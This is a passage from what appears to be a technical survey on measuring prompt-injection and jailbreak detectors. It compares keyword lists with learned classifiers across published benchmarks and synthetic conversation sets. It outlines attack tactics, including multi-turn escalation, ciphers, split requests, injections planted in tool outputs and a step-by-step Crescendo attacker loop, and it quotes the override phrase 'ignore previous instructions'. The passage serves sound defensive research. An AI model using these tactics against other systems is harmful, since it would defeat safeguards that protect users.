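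Tree-based classifiers can do well with thousands of word frequencies as features. Majhi and colleagues compared one such classifier, LightGBM, with Gemma-2B, a language model they had fine-tuned for the task. When training and test attacks came from the same sources, the two models' F1 scores were within one percentage point of each other, and LightGBM cost about a fifth as much to deploy. On text disguised with swapped letters and invisible characters, LightGBM's F1 was more than 26 points higher than Gemma-2B's. On attacks from unfamiliar sources, however, all the word-frequency classifiers had F1 scores below 0.43.

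A fine-tuned encoder is a language model that processes the whole text and whose internal weights change during training. It can use word order and context, so it can learn to distinguish "ignore the instructions" from "never ignore the instructions". It is also harder to explain and costs more to run. In the comparison by Majhi's team, even the cheapest one cost 45 times as much per request as a simple linear classifier.

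An operator can combine an encoder with hand-built features. Akinrele and Gowda trained a RoBERTa encoder, froze it, and used its output as one feature in a logistic regression, alongside their structural score.

### From turn scores to a conversation score

If the classifier scores each message separately, another step has to combine the scores. Taking the maximum lets one suspicious message flag the whole conversation, but each additional benign message adds another chance of a false alarm. Taking the average reduces that risk but can hide an attack. For example, one message at 0.9 and nine at 0.1 average 0.18.

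The classifier can instead read all the messages so far as one text, so that it can detect a request that an attacker has split into harmless-looking parts. However, a long conversation may not fit into the model's input.

Qiu and Li compared two inputs to a detector, the current message alone and all the user messages so far. The detector compares a text's embedding with typical harmful and benign examples. Their test set has 896 conversations, with attacks that replace words using a cipher and spread the instructions over several turns. In both settings, they flagged a conversation if its score reached the threshold at any turn, which is equivalent to using its highest score.

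| Input at each turn | Harmful conversations missed | Benign conversations flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | 36 of 568 (6.3%) | 168 of 328 (51.2%) | 77.2% |
| All user messages so far | 24 of 568 (4.2%) | 72 of 328 (22.0%) | 89.3% |

False positives and missed attacks both became less common, which moving the threshold alone could not have achieved. The history clearly helped on these attacks, but they were spread over several turns, where it should help most. Qiu and Li did not test averaging.

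The detector's FPR of 22% is still twice the 11% it had when it read each request as one complete prompt. The threshold had been chosen on complete prompts and evidently worked less well on partial conversations. A logistic regression on the same embeddings had an FPR of 10.7% on complete prompts, but it flagged every conversation, harmful or benign, in both turn-by-turn settings.

The evaluator should therefore combine the turn scores first and then set the threshold on the resulting scores of benign conversations.

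### Keeping training, validation and test data apart

The training data determine the classifier's weights. The validation data are for choosing between versions, and possibly for setting the threshold. The test data should not be used for either, because a version chosen for its test result will tend to look better than it is. Akinrele and Gowda split their main pool into 694 prompts for training, 149 for validation and 149 for testing.

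Computing features can also leak information. The word counts used for TF-IDF and the stored attacks used for a similarity feature must come from the training data alone. If the classifier trains on the same attacks that are stored, each has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the classifier learns from perfect matches that new attacks will hardly ever produce. To prevent this, the program should exclude each training attack from the search for its own nearest neighbour.

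Qiu and Li avoid this by using one part of the data to train the embeddings and choose the typical examples, and another to train their classifiers. One of their classifiers also uses the outputs of other classifiers as features. To get these outputs for the training data, they divide it into five parts and score each part with models trained on the other four.

Messages from one conversation should stay in the same data split because they share a subject and a writer. Nguyen and colleagues used 147 whole conversations for training and validation and 11 for testing. Qiu and Li grouped their multi-turn data more broadly, keeping all examples that pursue the same goal together.

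### Removing one feature family at a time

An ablation measures how much a feature family contributes. The evaluator removes the family, retrains the classifier, resets the threshold to give the same FPR, and records the change in the detection rate.

Retraining is essential after removing a feature, because the other weights depend on it. Deleting similarity from the invented logistic regression without retraining would give the paraphrased attack a score of 0.05, but only because the intercept of −3.0 was fitted with similarity in the model.

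When feature families overlap, removing any one of them can have little effect even though removing them together greatly reduces detection. Suppose a classifier catches 58% of attacks at a 95% true-negative rate (TNR). It catches 57% without keyword flags, 55% without word frequencies, and 40% without both. An evaluator who dropped both families because each removal alone had little effect would lose 18 percentage points. Training on each family alone, or removing related families together, reveals such overlaps.

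Ablations used to choose features should be run on validation data. Removing a feature often changes the detection rate only slightly, and with 100 attacks, one percentage point is a single attack. A paired bootstrap, which is also used to compare two detectors, shows whether the change is larger than sampling error.

### Learned detectors that rely on surface cues

A classifier trained on attacks that nearly all contain "ignore previous instructions" can make few training errors by giving those words large weights, in which case it has relearned the keyword list. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem using only benign prompts, so every flag or refusal was an error.

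The paper's abstract claims that inserting a single trigger word, meaning a word common in attacks, raises false refusals by up to 50%. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of one word. It compared the 113 NotInject sentences that contain three trigger words each with a different collection of benign prompts, and the two collections differ in more than those words. The largest difference was for Lakera Guard, which flagged 9.1% of the ordinary prompts and 58.5% of the sentences with trigger words.

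A second experiment is more informative, because it removed the trigger words from the same sentences.

| Detector | Flagged with trigger words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Trigger words account for more than half of the false alarms from ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 2. The other three detectors still flagged most of the same sentences without the trigger words, so something else in those sentences must also contribute to their false alarms.

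Li and colleagues also tested the effect of position, but in answering models fine-tuned to resist injections rather than in separate detectors. They put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt and counted how often the model failed to give a usable answer to each.

Before fine-tuning, Mistral, the model with the cleaner test, had a failure rate on general-knowledge questions of 2.7% for the first question and 2.3% for the second. The rates were 2.4% and 62.2% after fine-tuning with StruQ, and 1.1% and 89.6% after fine-tuning with SecAlign.

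The results for Llama 3 are harder to interpret because its prompt put the second question in a separate input field, and StruQ trains models to give instructions in data fields less authority. Llama 3 may have left some questions unanswered because the defence worked as intended. This explanation doesn't apply to Mistral, whose prompt had both questions in the same instruction.

A conversation classifier could learn a similar shortcut if the attacks in its training data always come in the last turn. An evaluator can test for this by moving the same harmless message to different places in a conversation and comparing the scores.

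### Gains from adding heuristics to an encoder

Surface cues can still be useful alongside other evidence. Ji, Li and Mao (2025), in *Detection Method for Prompt Injection*, combined a fine-tuned DeBERTa encoder with ten yes-or-no flags in a detector called DMPI-PMHFE. A small neural network then classifies each input using both the encoder's output and the flags.

Eight of the flags detect groups of words about themes such as ignoring instructions, urgency, secrecy or role-play, expanded with synonyms from a dictionary database. The other two detect series of question-and-answer examples and repeated words. The word groups include "great", "time" and "play", so a rule that flagged every match would stop many ordinary messages. In the combined detector, the network learns how much weight to give each flag.

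The table gives the published results for the encoder alone and for the full detector. The first test set resembles the training data, and the other two come from different sources.

| Test set | TPR, encoder alone | TPR, with flags | Precision, encoder alone | Precision, with flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeguard-v2 | 93.27% | 98.59% | 99.58% | 98.00% |
| ivanleomk-v2 | 91.75% | 93.93% | 97.67% | 98.22% |
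| deepset-v2 | 77.92% | 84.31% | 91.60% | 96.99% |

Judging by the figures, the detector raised about five times as many false positives on safeguard-v2 with the flags as without. The encoder alone might also have caught more attacks if its threshold had allowed that many false positives. On deepset-v2, the full detector caught about ten more of the 154 attacks and raised fewer false positives, so this objection doesn't apply there.

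Most of the extra detections on deepset-v2 came when Ji and colleagues added the flags for question-and-answer series and repetition. Adding the word groups raised the TPR only from 77.92% to 79.22%, although it also reduced false positives. They give one result for each version, so some of these differences may be due to chance variation between training runs. The published accuracy of the full detector on safeguard-v2 and deepset-v2 is slightly lower than would be expected from its precision and TPR. Ji and colleagues don't report detection rates at a fixed FPR.

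The training data may have helped the network use the flags sensibly. Ji's team added 3,000 generated prompts covering 15 attack patterns, with malicious and benign examples of each. A classifier that sees the same cue in both classes can't reduce its errors by treating every occurrence as an attack.

An evaluator can check whether a classifier has only relearned the keyword list by testing it on conversations that contain no listed phrase. A classifier that relies only on the listed phrases will have an AUC close to 0.5 on these conversations. In the invented test set from earlier, 40 attacks and 176 benign conversations contain no listed phrase, and the keyword count gives all of them the same score.

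## Comparing the two at the same false-positive rate

No published study appears to have tested a pure keyword heuristic and a multi-feature classifier on the same conversations and reported their detection rates at 90% and 95% true-negative rates (TNR). The available evidence comes from studies that each test part of this comparison, mostly on single prompts, so an operator who needs the whole comparison has to run it themselves.

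### Running the comparison

1. Remove duplicates, then split the conversations into a development set and a test set, keeping conversations from one user or template together.
2. Give the development set to the author of the keyword list and to the program that trains the classifier, then freeze both detectors.
3. Score every test conversation with both detectors and save the scores at full precision.
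4. Set both thresholds by the same rule, at false-positive rates (FPR) that the keyword score can actually reach.
5. Note which detectors caught each attack, and calculate the interval for the difference from these pairs.

Failing to check whether test prompts also appear in the training data favours the classifier, because unlike a keyword list, it can memorise them. Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, compared fingerprints of the training and test prompts and found that nearly a fifth of the test set had leaked into one classifier's training data.

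*PVDetector* (2026) uses the same threshold rule for its own detector, which is designed for single-purpose AI agents, and for every rival that needs a threshold. It sets each threshold so that the FPR is at most 1% on 100 benign queries, then tests on the remaining queries. However, one false positive in 100 queries is compatible with a true FPR of about 5%.

On the invented test set of 100 attacks and 200 benign conversations, the classifier caught 55 attacks at an FPR of 4%, and the keyword count caught 25. At an FPR of 12%, the classifier caught 73 and the keyword count caught 60. The table gives an invented breakdown of which attacks each one caught.

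| FPR of both | Caught by both | Classifier only | Keywords only | Neither | Difference in TPR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 21 | 34 | 4 | 41 | 30 points (19 to 41) |
| 12% | 52 | 21 | 8 | 19 | 13 points (3 to 23) |

With n attacks, of which b are caught only by the classifier and c only by the keywords,

standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

In the first row this is √(38 − 9) / 100, or 5.4 percentage points, and the interval extends 1.96 times that distance on either side of the difference. Treating the two detection rates as independent would widen the interval to between 17 and 43 points. Unlike the bootstrap, the formula leaves out the error from the benign sample. The "keywords only" column counts the attacks an operator would stop detecting by replacing the keyword list with the classifier.

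If two detectors were trained on different data, the evaluator can't attribute the difference in their results to their features. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* separates the effect of the classifier from that of the training data. In applications included in both probes' training data, the new probe flagged a median of 95% of the attacks that had succeeded against the agent, and the standard probe flagged 79%, with about the same number of flags overall. When the researchers trained the new kind of classifier on the standard data, it flagged 91%, so most of the gain came from the classifier and the rest from the new training data.

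### From word frequencies to fine-tuned encoders

Akinrele and Gowda come closest to this protocol. They started with a classifier that uses only word frequencies, added other kinds of features, and measured every version at the same false-positive rates.

Their training set has 504 attacks and 190 benign prompts. The prompts come from AdvBench, a collection of harmful prompts, JailbreakBench, which has harmful and benign prompts on similar subjects, and the deepset injection data. The familiar test set comes from the same three sources. Akinrele and Gowda also used three unfamiliar test sets, from which they removed anything that overlapped with the training pool:

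- 384 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 384 ordinary instructions from Alpaca
- 339 injections from a public collection and, as hard negatives, the 339 harmless NotInject sentences with attack-like words
- 1,993 injections and 1,993 benign prompts from Qualifire's injection benchmark

The simplest model is a logistic regression on TF-IDF word frequencies. The next version adds keyword flags for override language, references to system prompts, disregard of rules and role reassignment. Another adds the components of the structural score, which measures attempts to claim unwarranted authority. Another logistic regression uses only sentence embeddings. The three strongest models are fine-tuned RoBERTa, fine-tuned DeBERTa, and RoBERTa combined with the structural components.

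Each cell in the table gives the detection rate at an FPR of 5%, then at 10%, averaged over three random splits of the training pool.

| Model | Familiar data | HarmBench with Alpaca | Hard negatives | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 62% / 68% | 28% / 40% | 54% / 75% | 15% / 28% |
| TF-IDF, flags | 64% / 80% | 27% / 40% | 5% / 14% | 8% / 18% |
| TF-IDF, flags, structural components | 67% / 77% | 29% / 42% | 6% / 16% | 10% / 20% |
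| Sentence embeddings | 71% / 86% | 41% / 53% | 10% / 17% | 24% / 41% |
| RoBERTa | 96% / 98% | 58% / 63% | 35% / 57% | 31% / 47% |
| DeBERTa | 94% / 97% | 52% / 59% | 60% / 64% | 29% / 45% |
| RoBERTa, structural components | 96% / 98% | 59% / 63% | 44% / 53% | 31% / 48% |

At a 95% TNR, RoBERTa caught about twice as many attacks as the word-frequency model on both HarmBench with Alpaca and Qualifire. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap on Qualifire. The approximate formula for the variance of a detection rate gives an uncertainty of about 6 points either way, even without the benefit of pairing. The two models' results varied by only 2 or 3 points between splits.

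Despite this lead, RoBERTa detected Qualifire's attacks poorly. At a 95% TNR, it caught less than a third of them, compared with 96% of the familiar attacks. An operator who tested it only on familiar data would greatly overestimate how well it detects unfamiliar attacks.

Akinrele and Gowda also tested the prompt-injection scanner from LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf security toolkit. The scanner runs ProtectAI v2, which they did not train on their data. At an FPR of 5%, it caught 27% of the familiar attacks, 21% of the HarmBench prompts and 33% of the Qualifire injections. The Qualifire result is slightly higher than that of any model in the table. When the FPR was measured on the hard negatives, the scanner caught one attack out of 339 (0.3%). ProtectAI v2 is known to give many NotInject sentences high scores, so the threshold had to be above the scores of almost all the attacks.

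DeBERTa's average of 60% against the hard negatives is unreliable because the standard deviation over the three splits is 37 percentage points. With that mean and standard deviation, one of the three rates must be between 17% and 27% and another must be at least 81%. The test prompts were identical in all three runs, so the difference came from the training runs. A single run could have made DeBERTa look much better or much worse than the word-frequency model.

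### How keyword flags lowered the detection rate

Adding keyword flags to the word-frequency model cut its detection rate against the hard negatives from 54% to 5% at an FPR of 5%, and from 75% to 14% at 10%. Random scoring would detect 5% and 10% of attacks at those rates. The AUC fell less, from 0.92 to 0.78, because the model still ranked most attacks above most of the harmless sentences, even though the highest-scoring harmless sentences ranked above most attacks.

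With 339 harmless sentences, an FPR of 5% allows about 17 false positives and an FPR of 10% allows about 34. If 40 of the harmless sentences match a flag with a large weight and score above every attack without a match, both thresholds fall within the scores of those 40 sentences, and the detector misses all the attacks without a match.

Akinrele and Gowda don't report how many sentences matched, so this explanation is an inference, but their other results support it. They found that benign prompts full of trigger words distorted the thresholds. For one such group of prompts, even the model family with the best overall score detected no attacks at a 1% FPR.

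The training data probably made the problem worse. Few of the 190 benign prompts are likely to contain an override phrase, so high weights on the flags would have caused few errors in training. Ji and colleagues guarded against this by training their detector on malicious and benign examples of each attack pattern.

On the familiar data, the flags raised the detection rate at an FPR of 10% from 68% to 80%, so an evaluator who chose features on similar validation data would probably have kept them. That gain was measured with only 40 benign prompts, so the 10% limit allowed just four false positives. On the much larger Qualifire set, the flags lowered the rate from 28% to 18%.

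The structural components did little to repair the damage. They helped more when combined with RoBERTa, raising the detection rate against the hard negatives from 35% to 44% at an FPR of 5% and from 11% to 28% at 1%, but at 10% the rate fell from 57% to 53%. An encoder already provides strong evidence from context, and a few rules can help with some of the cases where its prediction is uncertain.

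### Why the simplest model did so well

Without the flags, the word-frequency model beat RoBERTa and the sentence embeddings against the hard negatives at both false-positive rates, and it beat DeBERTa at 10%. Akinrele and Gowda attribute this to wording that separates the two classes in this test set, including explicit override vocabulary in the attacks, and don't expect the result to hold on other data.

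The model probably used differences in wording other than override vocabulary, which can't be the whole explanation. If it were, flags for override language should have helped, but they ruined the result. The attacks come from one collection, while a language model wrote the NotInject sentences for another, so the two groups can differ in many ordinary words unrelated to attacks.

The HarmBench test has the same weakness, because every harmful prompt comes from one source and every ordinary instruction from another. A detector can do well by recognising dangerous subjects, even if it can't recognise an attempt to override instructions. Qualifire's attacks and benign prompts at least come from a single benchmark, on which the word-frequency model caught only 15% of attacks at an FPR of 5%. A stricter test would pair each attack with the same text with the attack removed.

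The size of the training set also limits the comparison, because 190 benign prompts can't represent the variety of harmless text. A fine-tuned encoder and a logistic regression may benefit differently from more data, so the ranking might change with 50,000 training prompts.

The thresholds behind the table come from the test sets, so each model has a separate one for every column. Akinrele and Gowda also report results at thresholds they chose on validation data, to balance the F1 scores of the two classes, and then kept fixed for testing. At these thresholds, RoBERTa and the word-frequency model were almost equally accurate on Qualifire, at 67.7% and 67.5%. RoBERTa's scores separated attacks from benign prompts better, but its accuracy at the fixed threshold barely reflected this.

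The study uses the flags and the structural rules only as features in larger models. Its results therefore show that keyword evidence can harm a classifier, but they don't include a detection rate for a keyword list alone at a 90% or 95% TNR.

### The effect of familiar-looking test data

RoBERTa dropped from 96% on familiar data to 31% on Qualifire, so some of a classifier's lead may come from having trained on similar text. Liu investigated how much by comparing fifteen released detectors at an FPR of 1% on three kinds of data. All fifteen are trained language models, so the study has no keyword baseline.

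Two of the test sets consist of text that an AI agent would receive from its tools. AgentDojo and τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for a retailer and an airline, both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and recorded the benign outputs. Liu then planted attacks in the simulated data, ran the calls again, and labelled an output as injected if it had changed. Searching for the attack text would have missed many injections, because AgentDojo changes where long lines break when it formats an output.

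In τ-bench, Liu planted the attacks in product names, which a seller on a marketplace could control. The third test set, BIPIA, has attacks inserted into emails, tables and programming answers.

The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors.

| Detector | TPR on AgentDojo | TPR on τ-bench | TPR on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
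| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A team that chose PIGuard for its BIPIA result would catch one in fifty AgentDojo injections. Liu measured how well detector rankings agreed across benchmarks using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Kendall's τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. Detectors' false-positive rates at their default thresholds were more consistent, with a τ of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks.

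PIGuard's training data is public, and Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in it. They include 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA intended for training, but none from the half intended for testing. Memorised attacks contributed little to the score, since PIGuard caught 97.9% of injections when Liu used both halves and 95.1% with the test half alone. The attacks in the two halves are similar and appear in the same kinds of emails and tables, which was apparently enough for PIGuard to detect attacks that weren't in its training data.

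Having seen an attack's wording in training gave PIGuard no measurable advantage when the surrounding text was new. Its training data contain 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the injections that used these 53 attacks and 55.8% of those that used the other nine.

Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no exact copies of the benchmarks' attacks in its training sources. Its developers trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, which look much like the test inputs. Liu concludes that detectors work on text whose form resembles their training inputs. The evidence is consistent with this conclusion, but Liu could search the training data of only these two detectors, and the search could detect only exact copies. The detectors also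 differ in size and design.

Liu also prompted two general-purpose language models to judge each tool output, given the user's request. At an FPR of 1%, the Llama-based one caught 55.3% of the AgentDojo injections, but the 95% interval was 26.6% to 75.2%. A few high-scoring benign outputs make the threshold unstable. Differences of ten or twenty points between detectors can therefore be hard to interpret at this rate, even with 585 benign outputs.

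An evaluator can make the results depend less on one choice of test data by holding out each dataset in turn, training on the rest and testing on the held-out one. *When Benchmarks Lie* does this with 18 datasets. Performance was lower than with random splits of the same data, and the best threshold varied widely across held-out datasets. For a comparison with keyword rules, whoever writes the keyword list should also do so without seeing the held-out dataset.

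### Conversation results at different false-positive rates

Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, tested whole conversations, but each detector had a different false-positive rate. Their detector, BAGEL, has nine small classifiers, each fine-tuned on a different dataset of single prompts. It averages the scores of all nine or of a random selection.

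The test set has 2,400 conversations from three datasets of multi-turn attacks. The table shows the results when each detector reads the conversation as one text. If a conversation is longer than 512 tokens (word fragments), BAGEL reads only the first 512.

| Detector | TPR | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, nine classifiers | 84.5% | 50.8% | 0.704 |
| BAGEL, five classifiers | 89.4% | 74.8% | 0.660 |
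| ToxicDetector | 51.4% | 6.7% | 0.647 |
| ShieldGemma | 16.5% | 10.0% | 0.258 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 11.4% | 6.2% | 0.192 |

BAGEL has the highest F1 score, which Hassan and colleagues emphasise. But the published rates imply that about 48% of the conversations were attacks, so a program that flags everything would have an F1 of about 0.65. BAGEL with five classifiers barely exceeds that. ToxicDetector has a higher balanced accuracy (the average of the TPR and the TNR) than BAGEL with nine classifiers, at 0.72 against 0.67.

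Neither measure shows which detector would catch more attacks at a 90% or 95% TNR. An operator could bring BAGEL's FPR down to ToxicDetector's 6.7% by ignoring a random 87% of its flags, but this would reduce its TPR to about 11%. Raising BAGEL's threshold would presumably work better, but the paper does not report the scores needed to tell whether its TPR would then be above or below ToxicDetector's 51.4%. Hassan and colleagues note that operators can adjust BAGEL's thresholds to reduce false positives, but they give no detection rates for such settings.

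The comparison is also uncertain in the other direction. If an operator randomly flagged enough of the conversations that ToxicDetector lets through to raise its FPR to 50.8%, its TPR would rise to about 74%. BAGEL's TPR is higher, at 84.5%, but lowering ToxicDetector's threshold instead might raise its TPR to the same level.

Two detectors can be compared without matching their false-positive rates if one catches more attacks and also raises fewer false alarms. ToxicDetector did better than ShieldGemma on both measures. BAGEL with nine classifiers also did better on both when it read the whole conversation than when it scored each turn separately and flagged the conversation if any turn was suspicious. The turn-by-turn version caught 82.0% of attacks and wrongly flagged 59.7% of benign conversations.

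### Pattern lists and classifiers close to a 90% true-negative rate

Hassan and colleagues' test on 5,340 single prompts includes a detector based mainly on patterns, LastLayer, which examines the structure of a prompt for signs of an attack. It caught 22.4% of the attacks at an FPR of 14.2%. ShieldGemma, a language model with 2 billion parameters, did better on both measures, catching 56.9% at an FPR of 6.8%. LastLayer is an imperfect substitute for a keyword list because it is partly closed and uses several modules.

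Corll compares hand-written patterns more directly with a learned classifier that counts runs of three to five characters. On 524 test prompts, the classifier's published precision and recall imply that it caught 238 of 248 attacks and flagged 31 of 276 benign prompts. That is a TPR of 96% at an FPR of 11.2%, just short of a 90% TNR. The small version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 110 attacks and flagged 14 benign prompts, a TPR of 44% at an FPR of 5.1%. Because the two FPRs differ, the 52-point gap in TPR overstates what the classifier would gain at a common FPR.

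Corll also tested 75 hand-written patterns, which caught 14.1% of attacks with a precision of 99.2%. If any match raises a flag, the only looser setting is to flag every prompt, so the patterns would still catch 14% at an allowed false-positive rate of 5% or 10%. Linear interpolation, which amounts to flagging some unmatched prompts at random, would raise this to about 18% and 23%. Both 14% and 23% are far below the classifier's 96%, though its false-positive rate was slightly above 10%.

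The comparison has some weaknesses. The pattern results probably come from a test set with more than 248 attacks, because catching 14.1% of 248 means catching 35, and even one false alarm would then reduce the precision to 97.2%. The classifier was also tested on prompts from the same curated collection as its training data, which Akinrele and Gowda's results show can be a large advantage. The direction of the difference is believable for prompts of this kind, but its size may not hold on others.

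*AgentDrift* (2026) tests detection in longer interactions, at close to a 90% TNR. Its benchmark contains complete records of AI agents' actions during tasks, some of them after an injection. A simple classifier using a keyword list and flags for messages to outside recipients caught 55.4% of the attacks, with an FPR of 10.5% on ordinary benign records and 11.6% on hard negatives. It caught most attacks that took over the agent completely, but almost none that succeeded partially or after a delay. The keyword feature contributed very little.

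The benchmark has no keyword score to compare with its baseline classifier's TPR of 55.4%, and Corll's keyword formula for scoring conversations has no classifier to compare with its TPR of 90.8%. The formula's TPR is higher even at a much lower FPR, but the difference mostly reflects the attacks used in each test. The formula's test attacks consist of phrases its patterns look for, while many of the benchmark's attacks leave few visible signs.

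## Making a synthetic set of conversations and testing it for giveaways

Few operators have enough confirmed attacks in their logs to build a test set, so evaluators often have a language model write one. This is cheap and provides a label for every conversation, but it can also create differences between the attack and benign conversations that are unrelated to the attacks.

### How a language model writes the two classes

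To create each benign conversation, a program sends the model a topic, a short description of the user and the number of turns to write. The model then writes both sides of the dialogue, for example eight messages between an assistant and someone planning a vegetable garden.

Attack conversations come from scripts or automated attackers. A script sets out the plan, such as three harmless questions about locks followed by a request to turn the answers into a guide for burglars. A language model then writes the wording. An automated attacker is a language model that plays the user in a conversation with a real target model and adapts to its answers. *PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) used an automated attack called Crescendo.

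1. The attacking model receives a harmful goal and opens with a harmless question on a related subject.
2. It builds on each answer to ask for something a little closer to the goal.
3. If the target refuses, the attacker can withdraw the last exchange and try another wording, at most twice per attack.
4. A third model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully it meets the goal. The attack succeeds when a score exceeds 0.8 and fails after eight turns.

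The recorded conversation leaves out the withdrawn exchanges. An operator's logs would probably include them, so these attacks look smoother in the dataset than they would in traffic.

In a scripted set, each conversation is labelled according to the script that produced it, even if nobody has read it. These labels can be wrong, because a model asked for an attack may produce a harmless lecture, and a benign dialogue may drift into something harmful. If 3% of the conversations labelled benign are attacks, a perfect detector will appear to have an FPR of 3%. A random sample from each class is worth reading, although finding no errors in 100 conversations still allows a true error rate of up to 3.6%.

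The instructions also settle questions that reasonable people disagree on. Corll labelled conversations with one injection among several harmless messages as benign, whereas Hu and colleagues labelled conversations with a single adversarial message as jailbreaks, so no detector can do well on both sets of labels.

### A benchmark of 14,038 conversations

Hu and colleagues built their detector's test set from public collections and generated conversations. It has 8,182 benign conversations and 5,856 jailbreaks. The conversations have 2 to 102 messages each, with a median of 8.

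| Benign conversations | Number | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| UltraChat, dialogues on general subjects | 2,937 | 4–14 |
| WildChat, real exchanges with ChatGPT | 2,800 | 4–86 |
| ShareGPT, ChatGPT conversations shared by users | 666 | 4–72 |
| OpenAssistant, crowd-sourced dialogues | 262 | 4–6 |
| SafeMTData, harmless questions on sensitive subjects | 192 | 4–12 |
| Generated: structured like an attack | 388 | 4–58 |
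| Generated: polite follow-ups | 390 | 4 |
| Generated: long conversations | 278 | 4–102 |
| Generated: discussions of security testing | 190 | 4–30 |
| Other | 79 | 4–5 |

The paper's main text counts UltraChat as real dialogue, but the appendix describes it as synthetic. If UltraChat is counted as synthetic, about half of the benign class is synthetic text. WildChat makes up about a third of the class.

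Most of the generated benign conversations are hard negatives, each kind aimed at a particular error. The long ones are meant to keep a detector from using length as a sign of an attack. In the polite follow-ups, a user thanks the assistant and asks for more, which can resemble an attacker persisting after a refusal.

| Attacks | Number | Messages | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual escalation | 1,695 | 4–32 | Generated |
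| Gradual escalation and boundary-pushing | 635 | 4–18 | Public collections |
| Personas and role-play | 1,003 | 4–14 | Public collection |
| Short appeals to trust or authority | 802 | 5–7 | Public collection |
| One adversarial message in a benign conversation | 729 | 9–31 | Generated |
| Harmless discussion, then a request to rewrite it as something harmful | 469 | 7–15 | Generated |
| Prompt injection | 318 | 2–12 | Generated |
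| Requests in a cipher defined by the user | 111 | 4–26 | Public collection |
| Harmful request split into pieces | 94 | 7–15 | Public collection |

Generated conversations make up 55% of the attacks. Hu and colleagues argue that attacks in public collections mostly use a few tactics, and that they can control how long a conversation runs and how quickly it escalates only by generating it.

At a threshold of 0.5, their detector caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks at an FPR of 2.8%. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the other systems they tested, caught 78.3% at 5.8%. The threshold can't explain this lead, because their detector did better on both measures. But the training data was similar to the test data, which may explain part of it. They trained the detector on 98,626 other conversations, which include the same four large benign collections and the same kinds of generated attack. They call the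 evaluation out-of-distribution, which seems too strong.

They also give no results for individual sources. Requests to rewrite a harmless discussion as something harmful make up 0.5% of the training attacks but 8% of the test attacks, so a separate detection rate for them would have shown how well the detector detects a tactic that was rare in its training data.

### What such a set can establish

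A synthetic set can show that a detector catches a pattern the evaluator has specified. If each of 300 conversations contains one malicious message near the end, and the detector flags 270 of those conversations at an acceptable false-positive rate, the detector can find such messages in text of this kind.

If the attacks and benign conversations match in other respects, the set can also show whether one feature adds to another. For example, sentence embeddings add to keyword flags if the two together detect more attacks than keyword flags alone at the same FPR.

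A synthetic set can also help check whether a new version of a detector is worse than the old one. The evaluator runs both versions on the same conversations and lists the attacks that only the old version caught. Realism matters less for this comparison, although a giveaway that both versions rely on could hide a drop in detection of real attacks.

The false-positive rate on generated conversations may differ from the rate on real users, because the generated benign class contains only the topics and habits that someone thought to request. The next step, measuring real conversations, is therefore necessary.

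The set also cannot be used to estimate how common attacks are in real use, because the evaluator chooses the share of attacks in it. Hu and colleagues, for example, report 95.9% precision on a set in which 42% of the conversations are attacks, and precision would be far lower where attacks are rare.

The evaluator also chooses the mix of attacks. A detector that catches 70% of conversations with one adversarial message and 95% of all other attacks would catch about 92% overall in the mix above, but 82.5% on a service where half of the attacks had one adversarial message. Reporting a rate for each kind of attack lets operators calculate the overall rate for their own mix.

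### Where giveaways come from

Length and turn count are the most common giveaways. If the attack script specifies ten messages and the benign prompt specifies six, a program that counts messages will separate the classes perfectly. Topic is another giveaway. If every attack is about malware and every benign dialogue is about cooking or travel, a classifier that only detects computing vocabulary will appear to detect attacks.

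Generated text is often more polished than what people type, so in a set with real benign conversations and generated attacks, spelling mistakes and abandoned sentences are signs that a conversation is benign. Each language model also tends to repeat certain phrases and ways of ending a message, so using one model for attacks and another for benign dialogues gives the classes different styles.

In the tables that Hu and colleagues publish, no named source contributes to both classes, so anything that distinguishes the sources could help a detector distinguish the classes. One less obvious difference is whether the number of messages is even or odd. A conversation that the user starts has an even number of messages if it ends with the assistant's answer, and an odd number if it ends with the user's message. The published range of message counts begins and ends with an even number for every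 named benign source, but with an odd number for six attack sources, which together supply 37% of the attacks. Hu and colleagues remove a final assistant answer before scoring, which should eliminate this giveaway, but someone who reused the data without that step could easily miss it.

Conversation length may also affect how Hu and colleagues interpret their detector. In a sample of 500 attacks and 500 benign conversations, one part of the model gave the 21st message 16 times as much weight in attacks as in benign conversations. They suggest that the model has learned to recognise escalation. It may also be that more of the attacks were long enough to have a 21st message. They don't report the average length of each class, so it is hard to tell whether length explains the difference.

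Giveaways tend to favour learned classifiers over keyword rules in a comparison. People write keyword rules using phrases that plausibly signal an attack, while training fits a classifier to any pattern that reduces its errors, including message counts and punctuation.

### The precedent in simulated network traffic

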